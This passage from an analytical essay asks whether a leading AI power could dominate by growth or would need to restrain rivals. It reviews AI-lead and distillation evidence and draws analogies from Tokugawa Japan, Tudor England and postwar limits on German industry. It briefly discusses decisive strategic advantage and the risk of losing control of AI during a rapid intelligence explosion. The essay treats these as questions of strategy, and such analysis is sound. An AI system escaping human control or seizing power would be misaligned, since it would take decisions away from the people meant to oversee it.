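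Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in comments on Davidson's piece that diffusion would matter much less than Davidson expects, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI made one country's research a hundred times faster, its rivals would still need months or years to take a product apart and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expects leaks to become rarer, because foreign spies could not recruit disgruntled employees if AIs did the research.

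Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, either their own or the leader's, and that copying should speed up along with invention. The two traced much of their disagreement to timing. Davidson accepted that a follower six months behind during a very fast intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) might copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected the explosion to eventually slow down. The follower would then get equally good AI, perhaps with years left to catch up while both sides built robots and factories. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to be well under way by then.

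Kokotajlo agreed that followers would eventually catch up if the leader left them alone, but he didn't expect the leader to do that. He argued that a superintelligent project that knew a rival was six months from matching it would look for ways to slow the rival down, and would probably find some. So although he is far more optimistic than Davidson that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world, he expects the leader to restrain its rivals as well.

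In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. A decisive advantage might require being at level 30 when everyone else is at level 15, and a lead of one level might bring very little. Followers can keep such a gap from opening by training on the answers of the leader's model or by stealing the model. AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a common five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced states. Followers that are desperate enough could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

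The paper also challenges the idea that an intelligence explosion would give the leader a decisive advantage. Such an advantage requires some person or group to stay in control of the AI, and a very rapid explosion makes losing control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of these points as conclusive, since AI could also help companies secure their models. But if they are right about sabotage, a leader could hardly rely on growth alone, because it would have to prevent attacks until it had outgrown its rivals.

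A huge economy might not bring supremacy. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that his piece should have dealt with this, but replied that an economy so far ahead would probably develop technology that could disable a rival's nuclear forces. That may be true, but the leader would then be disarming other countries as well as outgrowing them.

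### How far followers lag behind

AI development shows how long a lead lasts when some diffusion is allowed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared American and Chinese models on an index that combines many tests. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Estimates of the lag in 2026 depend heavily on what the testers measure. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was only about two months. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests, but both scored close to the maximum, which makes models look closer in ability than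 they are. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

Something similar happened in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a popular ranking of text models. But the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the overall performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record, though a percentage like this is a poor guide to how many months of work remain.

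Models that anyone can download are also close behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that these models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI finds that they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. All these comparisons cover only released models, so a developer that kept its best system secret could have a longer lead than they show.

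The lag would also be longer if followers couldn't copy the leader's models, but nobody knows by how much. Copying a model by training on its answers is called distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found, for example, that researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Chinese model. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

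*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic has attributed more than 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies. But SCSP warns that test scores cannot show how much of these companies' progress came from copying and how much from their own work. The copying goes both ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on top of Chinese models.

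*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) asks the more useful question of what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. A leader that withholds its discoveries can reduce only the second part. If most Chinese capability is homegrown, withholding won't protect the lead for long.

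A partial test began in late 2026. The American government is cracking down on chips and American AI companies are cracking down on access to their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. A nine-month lag would still be within the range that Epoch AI recorded before the crackdown.

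The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, examines whether AI could separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did. It describes an American strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports may make other countries dependent on American technology, but they are also one of the main ways technology spreads.

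A lead of several months could still be decisive if growth became fast enough. Suppose two economies follow the same path seven months apart. If output doubles every year, the leader is only about 1.5 times as large. If it doubles every month, the leader is 128 times as large. Davidson's guess for the period just after AGI is that the stock of machines and factories would double about once a year. (An economy needn't trail by as many months as its AI models do, so this is only a rough guide.)

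The same arithmetic applies to a single company. Davidson imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and nine months before a competitor catches up. It owns $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else within nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson originally thought this unlikely. He later called it more plausible because he decided that the scenario should start after a burst of software progress, when the company's AI would be much more capable.

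### Space and the end of growth

Growth can't accelerate forever, because technology eventually approaches its limits or the economy runs out of energy and materials. A follower can then catch up even without copying the leader. In the worked example, if the larger economy stopped growing at 100 in year 49, the smaller one would reach 100 in year 99. Faster growth alone therefore couldn't keep a country ahead permanently.

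Davidson suggests that the leader could use its temporary lead to take resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system, its share would stay at 90 percent even after everyone had the same technology. It is less clear whether a country with only 60 percent could take nearly everything. It might if the first country to arrive could keep the others out, but the others would have strong reason to stop it before it left.

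Even seizing 90 percent of the Sun's energy output wouldn't protect the leader from a rival that becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, because the remaining 10 percent would give other countries about a hundred million times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun today.

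## Private armies and private wealth in Tokugawa Japan and Tudor England

A ruler who can't count on outgrowing his subordinates can still forbid them particular things. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, imposed such bans on some 250 lords who together held far more land than the shoguns did. Henry VII, who ruled England from 1485 to 1509, imposed them on about sixty noble families. Both regimes tried to become the only power in their country able to fight a war, but neither capped what a subordinate could own.

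### The shogunate's rules

Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated a coalition of rival lords in 1600 and three years later took the title of shogun, formally the emperor's military deputy. Officials measured land by the rice it could yield, in koku of about 150 kilograms. The shogun's lands came to about six million koku, a fifth of the country's total, and the largest lord's to about one million. The shogun was therefore much stronger than any single lord but much weaker than all of them combined.

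According to Fujii's *Bureaucracy and Army in Tokugawa Japan* (1989), the shogunate also lacked the organisation and finances to rule the whole country itself. It left the lords to run their own domains. The lords set their own taxes, judged their own subjects and kept their own soldiers (Steele, Paik and Tanaka 2017, *Constraining the Samurai*), and they paid the shogun no regular tax. But they could not fight one another, form alliances (even by marriage) or conduct diplomacy. Towards the lords, at least, the shogunate looked much like a minimal singleton, although it governed only one country.

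Four further rules kept the lords from becoming rivals. In 1615 the shogunate ordered each lord to pull down all but one of his castles, and it banned new castles and unauthorised repairs. Fukushima Masanori, who had fought on Ieyasu's side in 1600, repaired Hiroshima castle without permission and lost about nine tenths of his lands in 1619.

The shogunate regulated ships with a capability threshold. In 1609 it confiscated the western lords' ships that could carry more than 500 koku, about 75 tonnes, and in 1635 it banned such ships everywhere. It exempted merchant vessels a few years later, so the ban restricted naval power but not most freight.

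The limits on foreign trade came closer to a growth cap. Takatsuki (2024) explains in *The Financial Dealings of the Lord Class* that lords could invest in trade through merchants in Nagasaki until the 1630s, but from 1639 they could neither do this nor deal directly with foreign merchants. They lost a source of income and easy access to foreign weapons and allies. One exception was Satsuma, a domain in the far south-west, which had conquered the Ryukyu kingdom (now Okinawa) in 1609 and continued to get Chinese goods through it.

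The last rule, alternate attendance, required lords to spend every other year in the shogun's capital, Edo, now Tokyo, and their wives and heirs to live there permanently as hostages. In 1635 the shogunate made this compulsory for the lords outside its original circle of allies, and in 1642 it did the same for the rest. Guards at highway checkpoints looked for guns going into Edo and for women leaving it.

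Amyx (1997) argues in *Sankin Kotai* that the hostages also protected the lords from one another. Before 1600 a lord could exchange hostages with only a few neighbours, but under the Tokugawa every lord's family was in Edo. Even a lord willing to sacrifice his own family would endanger everyone else's by attacking the city, so the other lords had reason to watch him and resist. The soldiers that lords brought with them also strengthened the capital's defences. On this account, the shogun stayed supreme more by making it very hard to form a coalition against him than through his own wealth.

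The arrangement was far from minimal for ordinary people. By 1868 some villages handed over 15 percent of their rice and others 70 percent, and the shogunate mostly let the lords set the rates. Steele and colleagues cite records of 1,787 peasant protests and revolts, and find that domains with insurrections ended up with tax rates about 5 percent lower than similar domains. This is a milder version of Yudkowsky's worry about rulers behind impenetrable walls, because a central power that leaves its subordinates alone lets them treat their subjects as they like.

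### What attendance cost, and whether cost was the point

If the shogunate designed attendance to keep the lords poor, it was an indirect cap on growth, and the case would support the objection to the minimal singleton. Estimates of the cost range from 5 to 70 percent of a domain's budget, largely because they measure different things.

The journey itself was usually a small part of the cost, and living in Edo cost much more. In 1752 Kumamoto spent about 5 percent of its budget on the journey, by Takatsuki's figures, and about 16 percent on Edo, Kyoto and Osaka together, for a total of around 21 percent. In 1688 Tosa spent 300 kan of silver out of 3,953 on the journey, or about 8 percent, according to SamuraiWiki's *Sankin kotai*. It spent another 1,422 kan on its mansion in Edo, which brought the total to 44 percent. In Fukui in 1849, the journey cost about 1,900 gold ryō and the stay in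 Edo more than 40,000, according to the Fukui Prefectural Archives' *Tenpō bukan*, a guide for schools.

The higher estimates include some costs that attendance didn't cause. SamuraiWiki's range of 40 to 70 percent comes from the historian Luke Roberts. Tosa's figure rises from 44 to 70 percent if loan repayments are included, but only some of those loans had paid for attendance. Steele and colleagues cite the historian Marius Jansen's figure of two thirds of Tosa's revenue in the nineteenth century, but this covers the lord's estates at home as well as in Edo, including the samurai who staffed them, many of whom he would have had to pay anyway. The travel site Nakasendo Way gives 25 percent as the usual estimate. For most domains, between a fifth and a half seems a fair estimate of the whole burden.

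The idea that the shogunate wanted to ruin the lords goes back at least to the scholar Ogyū Sorai (d. 1728). *Alternate Attendance Parades in the Japanese Domain of Satsuma, 17th-18th Centuries* (Clements 2022) notes that it remained the main view until recently. The historian Yamamoto Hirofumi rejects it. In his view, summarised in the Japanese teaching text *"Daimyō kyūbōka" setsu no doko ga machigai?*, the purpose of alternate attendance was to make lords come and swear allegiance, and poverty was only a result. In the edict of 1635, the shogunate told lords to bring fewer followers because large retinues were a cost to the provinces and a hardship for the people.

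The lords mostly ignored such instructions. *Lordly Pageantry* (Vaporis, 2005) reports that the lord of Tosa brought 2,775 men in 1690, when the rules called for about 1,800. In 1721 the shogunate limited the largest domains to 450 men, and the lord of Kaga was bringing about 3,000. Some lords hired labourers just to make the procession look longer as it entered a town. The shogunate limited numbers partly for thrift and partly to keep hostile armies out of its capital, but the lords were plainly spending for status.

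An episode in the 1720s also counts against the older view. The shogun Yoshimune, who was short of money, cut each stay in Edo to six months in exchange for a levy of rice equal to 1 percent of a lord's rated output. About eight years later, when his finances had improved, he ended the levy and restored the full year. A ruler who mainly wanted poor lords would be unlikely to have offered them relief for so small a levy, and his decision to restore the full year suggests that he valued their presence. Amyx counts the expense of attendance among the factors that kept lords militarily weak, and the shoguns may well have welcomed it. The early shoguns also demanded so much help with castles and public works that even the richest lords struggled.

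Attendance cost the lords money, but little of it reached the shogun. The money went to innkeepers, builders and above all merchants, because lords had to sell their tax rice for cash in Osaka and borrow against the next harvest. Amyx credits the system with creating much of Japan's national market. So a rule that held back potential rivals helped the wider economy grow, although the shogun had no good way to tax that growth.

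### How Satsuma and Chōshū grew strong

The arrangement kept Japan free of major wars for more than two centuries. The two domains that ended it, Satsuma and Chōshū, had both been on the losing side in 1600 and lay far from Edo. Their official ratings, about 770,000 and 370,000 koku, together came to less than a fifth of the shogun's. But the ratings had changed little since the seventeenth century. By the end, Chōshū's real output was about twice its rating, and its lord could tax all of that output.

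Satsuma and Chōshū were both deep in debt by the 1830s. Satsuma owed about five million ryō, and its finance official Zusho Hirosato told the lenders that it would repay them over 250 years, without interest. The lenders could do little because, as Takatsuki explains, the shogunate would almost never order a lord to repay a commoner. Satsuma also forced islanders to grow sugar, which it bought cheaply and sold in Osaka. Chōshū had started a savings fund in the eighteenth century with revenue from newly surveyed land. It kept the fund out of its ordinary budget, even in bad years, and later used it to buy weapons. Satsuma also had an unusually large number of potential soldiers, since samurai families made up about a quarter of its people, compared with 6 or 7 percent nationwide.

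Apart from some smuggling through Ryukyu, little of this broke the shogunate's rules. The domains had grown without crossing the thresholds. Their money was not much of a threat as long as they couldn't buy modern weapons.

That changed after Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with an American squadron in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate lifted its ban on large ships the same year, because it now needed the lords to defend the coast. Within a few years, foreign merchants in the newly opened ports were selling steamships and rifles. In 1862 the shogunate cut the lords' required attendance in Edo to once every three years and let the hostages go home. By some estimates, 360,000 people left Edo in the 1860s. Lords released from their duties began to meet and plot in Kyoto.

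Satsuma and Chōshū first tried to resist the foreigners and lost. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and a fleet from four Western countries destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns a year later. Both domains then bought Western arms in earnest. When the shogunate tried to restore attendance in 1864, many lords made excuses. The last lord of Satsuma pleaded illness, foot injuries and a need for hot springs, and never attended.

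In 1865 Chōshū bought about 7,000 rifles in Satsuma's name, and early in 1866 the two domains formed a secret alliance. The shogunate's invasion of Chōshū that summer failed. In January 1868 troops from the two domains defeated a shogunal force about three times their size near Kyoto, and the shogunate collapsed within months.

Some of this decline began before Perry. Clements notes that from the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate could no longer enforce set times for attendance. But it is hard to see how two domains with a fifth as much land as the shogun could have won while he held their heirs and they had no source of modern weapons. Amyx adds that the system was good at preventing fights but much worse at winning them. Once foreign powers were near, every lord also had to wonder whether his neighbour was secretly allied with one.

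A singleton with nothing outside its domain would never face an outsider like Perry, but it could face the same problem if somebody inside invented a weapon that its thresholds didn't cover. The shogunate had allowed its lords to accumulate money for two hundred years, and Chōshū needed only a few years to turn its savings into an army that could defeat the shogunate's.

### Henry VII and the English nobility

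Henry VII knew from experience that a private army could decide who was king. At the battle of Bosworth in 1485, Sir William Stanley's followers joined the fighting late on Henry's side and won him the crown. English lords kept such followers by retaining, which meant giving men a fee and the lord's badge or uniform in return for service, including in war.

Parliament passed laws against unlicensed retaining in 1487 and 1504. The second set a fine of £5 a month for each man. At that rate, Lord Bergavenny owed about £70,000 in 1507 for keeping 471 men, far more than he could pay, and Henry settled for £5,000 in instalments. Henry could not abolish retaining altogether, because he had no standing army and needed the nobles' men to put down rebellions, but he wanted to decide who kept them. The crown also took over castles when it convicted their owners of treason. Stanley was beheaded in 1495,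 and Henry got his castle at Holt and a large store of cash.

Henry's other tool was the recognisance, a formal acknowledgement of a debt to the king that a noble had to pay only if he broke a condition such as loyalty or good behaviour. By the historian J. R. Lander's count, cited in the school handout *Bonds and recognisances*, 46 of 62 noble families were under some financial hold during the reign, 36 of them through bonds or recognisances. Edmund Dudley, one of the king's chief collectors, wrote afterwards that Henry had wanted many people in danger at his pleasure.

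Some of these agreements closely resembled the shogun's. In one from the early 1490s, in British History Online's *Close Rolls, Henry VII*, the marquis of Dorset had to find guarantors for £10,000, give the king control over his heir's upbringing and marriage, and pay for the boy to live in the king's service. Others were closer to ordinary debts. In a royal account book, Tudor Chamber Books' *BL Add MS 21480 folio 46r (Recognisances), 1504*, Lord Dacre and three others promised 100 marks a year for three years so that one of them could take possession of his lands. Lander's total therefore counts the families that owed the king something, and we can't tell from it how many he had singled out as dangerous.

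The bonds let a noble keep his wealth but made him forfeit it if he misbehaved. This can work better than a cap, since a rich man has more to lose. But it depended on a king who was feared and who read the accounts himself. When Henry died in 1509, his son had Dudley arrested and later executed, and cancelled many of the bonds.

The ban on private armies lasted much longer, though it took most of the century to become effective. In 1569 two northern earls still raised several thousand men against Elizabeth I, but they fled within weeks. When the earl of Essex tried to start a revolt in London in 1601, he had about 300 followers and failed within a day.

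By then the nobles were falling behind the crown, and they later fell much further behind the state. In 1660 Parliament abolished the king's right to control the heirs of his landholders, which Henry had used so profitably, and gave the crown a tax on drink instead. Economic historians estimate that taxes took 3 or 4 percent of national income in the 1680s and almost a fifth during the wars against Napoleon. Many nobles were by then far richer than their ancestors under Henry VII, but nobody needed to limit their wealth, because no private fortune could pay for anything like the British army or navy.

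The monopoly on force helped the English state much more than it helped its kings. In the 1640s, Parliament used new taxes to pay for its army, defeated Charles I and executed him. James II lost his throne in 1688. The state kept its monopoly after both kings fell, but other people controlled it.

### The comparison with a liberal state

Defenders of a minimal singleton can point out that England became a liberal state. Such states ban private armies but do not cap private fortunes, and few people think they must hold down their citizens' incomes to survive. Defenders can argue that a singleton could do the same.

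Much of the answer lies in taxation. Suppose the state collects a share τ of everyone's income, and its richest subject earns a share w of the total. The state then has

τ / (w(1 − τ))

times as much as that subject keeps. If taxes take 20 percent and the richest subject earns 1 percent of all income, the state has 25 times as much. The size of the economy drops out of the formula, so everyone can grow as fast as they like without weakening the state. The shogun had no such protection, because he couldn't regularly tax his lords. When Chōshū's harvests doubled, he got nothing.

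The comparison could fail if one subject earned a large enough share of all income. By the same formula and at the same tax rate, a subject who earns a quarter of all income keeps as much as the state collects, and one who earns half keeps twice as much. A liberal state can ignore the size of fortunes partly because none has come close to this. If growth speeds up with size, as in Davidson's model, one firm or region might reach such a share, and the state would then have to raise its taxes or break up the rival. It would also need to notice in time, which was easier when the threat was hundreds of armed men in a lord's colours, who were hard to hide and took months to equip and train.

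Japan's merchants are some evidence that people with wealth but no armed force stay subordinate. They became rich enough to finance most of the lords, but they could not make a lord repay them, and the shogunate regularly demanded semi-compulsory loans from them. The merchants changed Japan a great deal, but armed domains overthrew the government.

English history is less reassuring, because the rich got into the government. Thomas Pitt, who made his money trading with India, bought the land at Old Sarum in 1691. Almost nobody lived there, but it sent two members to Parliament, and the landowner could in practice choose them. His grandson William entered Parliament for Old Sarum in 1735 and later led the country. In 1815 a Parliament full of landowners restricted imports of foreign grain, which kept bread expensive and rents high. None of this threatened the state's monopoly on force, because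 the landowners didn't need private armies while the state's army enforced the laws they wrote.

A singleton that the rich had captured in this way would still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but it might not stay minimal for long, since the rich could use its supremacy for whatever they wanted. A ban on private armies would not prevent this, but a limit on fortunes might, so the objection is stronger here than in the case of armed rivals.

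Narrower remedies restrict what money can buy. Britain abolished Old Sarum's seats in 1832, introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and capped candidates' election spending in 1883. These laws made it much harder to buy a seat, without limiting private fortunes. But they did not cover newspapers. Alfred Harmsworth founded the *Daily Mail* in 1896, bought *The Times* in 1908, and used both papers to help bring down a prime minister during the First World War.

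## Limits on German industry after 1945

Britain could ignore private fortunes because none could pay for a rival army, but the Allies who defeated Germany in 1945 were more concerned about the wealth of a whole country. The 1919 peace treaty had limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbidden it tanks and aircraft, yet twenty years later German industry equipped an army that conquered most of Europe. This time the Allies tried to limit the economy itself, but within a year and a half two of them had begun to abandon the effort.

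### The argument for removing heavy industry

Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury Secretary, made the best-known proposal. His department's plan, in Teaching American History's *Documents on Plans for Postwar Germany* (1944), would have disarmed Germany, split most of it into two states and put the Ruhr, its main coal and steel region, under international control. The plan would also have given German industrial equipment to the countries Germany had devastated.

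The Department of the Treasury argued in an undated memorandum that the Allies had to take away Germany's means of fighting, because the Germans might still want to fight. It said a strong industrial Germany could start another world war within twenty or thirty years despite disarmament and supervision, so Germany had to lose its chemical, metallurgical and electrical industries. The Treasury also wanted to build up heavy industry in the neighbouring countries, which would have weakened Germany relative to them even if its own output had stayed the same.

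Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill adopted the idea in Quebec in September 1944. Their reason, according to the *Memorandum initialed by President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill* (1944), was that the same three industries could easily switch from peace to war. They looked forward to a Germany that was mainly "agricultural and pastoral". Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had said the day before that the plan attracted him but he had not had time to study it, according to the *Memorandum by the British Paymaster-General* (1944). Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, disliked it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes him comparing it to turning the Black Country, an English industrial region, into rural Devonshire.

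Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, objected in a letter to Roosevelt. Much of Europe depended on the coal and steel of the Ruhr and the Saar, and industry had let Germany support about thirty million more people than its farmland could feed. Stimson thought deliberately impoverishing Germany would lead to war. He preferred to use controls, trusteeship or foreign ownership to prevent the misuse of German industry.

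Much of the disagreement was about whether supervision could work. After the First World War, Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927, but the German army still evaded the Treaty of Versailles, partly by testing tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union. This supports the Treasury's view. But none of the victors used force when Hitler openly broke the treaty in 1935, so the episode doesn't show whether limits on weapons would have failed if enforced.

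### The plan of March 1946

Roosevelt backed away from Morgenthau's plan after newspapers reported it, but a milder version survived. In March 1946 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed on a Level of Industry Plan to reduce German industry to about 50 to 55 percent of its 1938 level. The plan followed a rule from the 1945 Potsdam conference that Germans should live no better than the average European, excluding Britain and the Soviet Union. *A Year of Potsdam*, a report by OMGUS, the American military government, contains the plan's text.

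| Product | Before the war | Permitted level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | 645 million marks (1938) | 74 million marks | 11% |
| Passenger cars | 245,000 (1936) | 40,000 | 16% |
| Steel output | 19.2 million tons (1936) | 5.8 million tons | 30% |
| Heavy engineering | 1,394 million marks (1938) | 432 million marks | 31% |
| Basic chemicals | 920 million marks (1936) | 368 million marks | 40% |
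| Cement | 11.7 million tons (1936) | 8 million tons | 68% |
| Farm machinery other than tractors | 323 million marks (1938) | 258 million marks | 80% |

Time magazine reported that the steel limit was a compromise between a Soviet figure of 3 million tons and a British one of 12 million. It put the limit at about 25 percent of the prewar level, probably because it used a year of higher output than 1936 for comparison. Germany could keep 7.5 million tons of steelmaking capacity, preferably in its older plants.

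The plan banned Germany from making weapons, aircraft and seagoing ships, along with materials and machines that arms makers needed, such as aluminium, magnesium, radio transmitters and the heavier machine tools. Factories could keep making synthetic oil, synthetic rubber, ball bearings and synthetic ammonia only until Germany could pay for imports. The plan set no limit on the output of furniture, glass, ceramics and bicycles, and the Allies wanted as much coal as the mines could produce.

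The Allies planned to send factories above the permitted level to other countries as reparations. By 1950 they had removed equipment from 706 plants in western Germany and cut its steelmaking capacity by 6.7 million tons.

A country that caps a competitor's industry can also profit from the cap. An American policy statement in the online archive German History in Documents and Images denied any wish to protect American markets from German goods, and opposed other countries' attempts to use industrial disarmament for their own ends. A singleton whose supporters owned factories would also invite suspicion of commercial self-interest whenever it capped other people's factories.

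### Food, fertiliser and spare parts

Former American president Herbert Hoover toured Germany in early 1947 to study its economy. His report in the Office of Military Government for Germany's *Military Government Weekly Information Bulletin* (1947) estimated that American and British taxpayers were paying nearly $600 million a year just to prevent starvation in their two zones.

Hoover doubted that Germany could ever feed itself under the plan. He estimated that it would have to import more than $1.25 billion worth of food and animal feed a year. In 1936 it had exported about $2.7 billion in goods at 1947 prices, but about $1.9 billion of this came from heavy industries that the plan restricted. Even if the other industries had regained their prewar exports, the remaining $0.8 billion would not have paid for these imports.

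Ammonia illustrates the difficulty, because factories use it to make both explosives and fertiliser. By Hoover's figures, Germany could still produce about 700,000 tons of nitrogen a year, and the plan would eventually have cut this to under 200,000. German farmers would then have grown less, and the occupiers would have had to send more food. They were already supplying oil and nitrogen worth $70 million a year that Hoover thought Germany could have made itself.

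The rest of Europe suffered too. *Our Stake in German Economic Recovery* (Szymczak, 1947), a speech by the head of the American military government's economics division, reported that Austria, the Netherlands and Poland lacked spare parts from Germany. Before the war, the Dutch had traded vegetables to Germany for steel and machinery. Without that trade, they needed American credit to buy American machines. Hoover added that iron mines in France and Sweden would stand idle until somebody built new steelworks elsewhere.

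Szymczak also doubted that anyone could separate peaceful industries from warlike ones. The most harmless might conceivably serve a war, and the dangerous ones were often indispensable in peacetime. Hoover concluded from much the same observation that limits on industry were the wrong tool. He wanted to abolish the army and the arms factories, and thought that about forty intelligent inspectors could make sure that nobody was producing weapons. After the experience of the 1920s this was optimistic, although he also expected the Allies to keep Germany disarmed for a generation or two. (He was careless with some of the plan's figures. He gave the limit on machine tools as 38 percent, for example, when it was 11.4.)

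The cap only partly caused the shortages. Industrial output in the American zone peaked at 44 percent of its 1936 level in November 1946, and a severe winter brought it down to 29 percent by February. The plan's general ceiling was about 70 to 75 percent of the 1936 level, so most factories were well below it. They were short of coal, food and transport, and the borders between the zones cut them off from their suppliers. The plan did more immediate harm by creating uncertainty. Hoover reported that Germans did not know which plants the Allies would remove, and so did not know where to start rebuilding.

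### From 5.8 million tons to no limit

In August 1947 the United States and Britain, which had merged their zones economically that January, raised the ceiling on industry there to roughly the level of 1936. German History in Documents and Images' *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (1947) gives their reasons. They had calculated that the old steel limit was too low even for the industry the old plan permitted. They had also calculated that for the unrestricted industries to earn all the extra money for imports, their exports would have to rise by about 90 percent, which was "obviously impracticable".

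The new steel limit was 10.7 million tons for the two zones alone. Time's *The Road Back* reported that experts did not expect output to reach the limit before 1951, even with good luck. But the area had 6 million more people than in 1936, with more refugees expected, so the permitted capacity per person was still only about 75 percent of the 1936 level. The bans on aluminium and magnesium remained.

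In 1949 the Western powers limited West German steel output to 11.1 million tons a year. The country made about 12 million tons the following year. By then the Korean War had begun, and the Western powers agreed to permit extra steel that would help their own defence. The limit ended in 1952. By 1960 West Germany was making about 34 million tons a year, almost six times what the Allies had once permitted for all of Germany.

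### What replaced the caps

The Allies replaced the caps with a mixture of integration, capability thresholds and protection by a stronger power.

Integration began with the Ruhr when Western governments, meeting in London in March 1948, approved principles for an international agency to control the region's coal, coke and steel. The text, published by the State Department (1948), allowed for a later agreement to coordinate these resources with those of other areas. In 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed a similar arrangement. The European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952, put the coal and steel industries of West Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries under one authority. German industry could grow, but under rules that also bound the French. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, recalled Schuman telling him that rearmament always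 showed first in the production of coal, iron and steel, so the Community would give each member early warning about the others.

The thresholds came in October 1954, when Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The definitions in *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (German History in Documents and Images, 1954) exclude equipment and materials for civilian purposes and for scientific, medical and industrial research, so a chemical firm could make as much of a toxic substance as its peaceful customers needed. The protocol also forbade long-range missiles, strategic bombers, submarines above 350 tons and all warships above 3,000 tons. West Germany's allies could relax these limits by a two-thirds vote, and they lifted them over the following decades.

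The Press' *German Occupation To End As Quickly As Possible* (1954) reported that an international agency would check that members observed the bans and would control the stocks of certain weapons held by every member on the European mainland. Eden told the House of Commons that Adenauer's declaration was "a voluntary act" (Hansard, 1954). It was part of a settlement that gave West Germany, in return, an end to the occupation and a place in NATO, the American-led alliance.

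The promise covered making weapons in West Germany but not owning them or making them abroad. When an MP asked about ownership, Eden replied that another protocol already provided adequate control, according to Hansard. In 1957 and 1958 West Germany discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy, but Charles de Gaulle ended the talks after he returned to power in France. West Germany did not renounce all routes to nuclear weapons until it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

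West Germany joined NATO in 1955, and the alliance protected it. The *Protocol on the Accession of the Federal Republic of Germany* (1954) records West Germany's promise to do nothing inconsistent with the alliance's strictly defensive character. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the country, Britain promised to keep four divisions on the continent, and West Germany put its combat forces under NATO command. The foreign troops defended West Germany against the Soviet Union, but they would also have made it very difficult for West Germany to fight a war on its own.

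### Whether it took a common enemy

A defender of growth caps can reply that enriching Germany was safe only because the Soviet threat aligned its interests with those of its former enemies. West Germany was on the front line and needed American help, so it had little reason to turn its new wealth against the West. The extra steel of 1950 and the army that followed were both responses to that threat.

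The timing partly supports this reply. The relaxation began for economic reasons, and the August 1947 plan justified it by the needs of Germany and Europe. But relations with the Soviet Union were already worsening, and it is hard to believe that France would have accepted a German army ten years after the war without a common enemy. The Treasury had expected the opposite result, warning in its memorandum that building Germany up as a bulwark against Russia would "inevitably lead to a third World War".

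The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, a year after Germany reunified with about 80 million people and the largest economy in Europe. Nobody reimposed limits on German industry. The French president, François Mitterrand, worried about German power and pressed for a common European currency, which was another form of integration. Germany also agreed in 1990 to limit its armed forces to 370,000. The arrangement may have needed a common enemy to start, but it continued after the Soviet Union was gone. By then, though, Germany had been a democracy for four decades, and American troops were still stationed there.

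A singleton could protect its subjects from one another, even if nothing lay outside its domain to serve as a common enemy. In Amyx's account of Tokugawa Japan, the lords had a reason to support the shogun's peace because each feared the others. A state that trusts the singleton to stop its neighbours from attacking has less need to turn its wealth into weapons.

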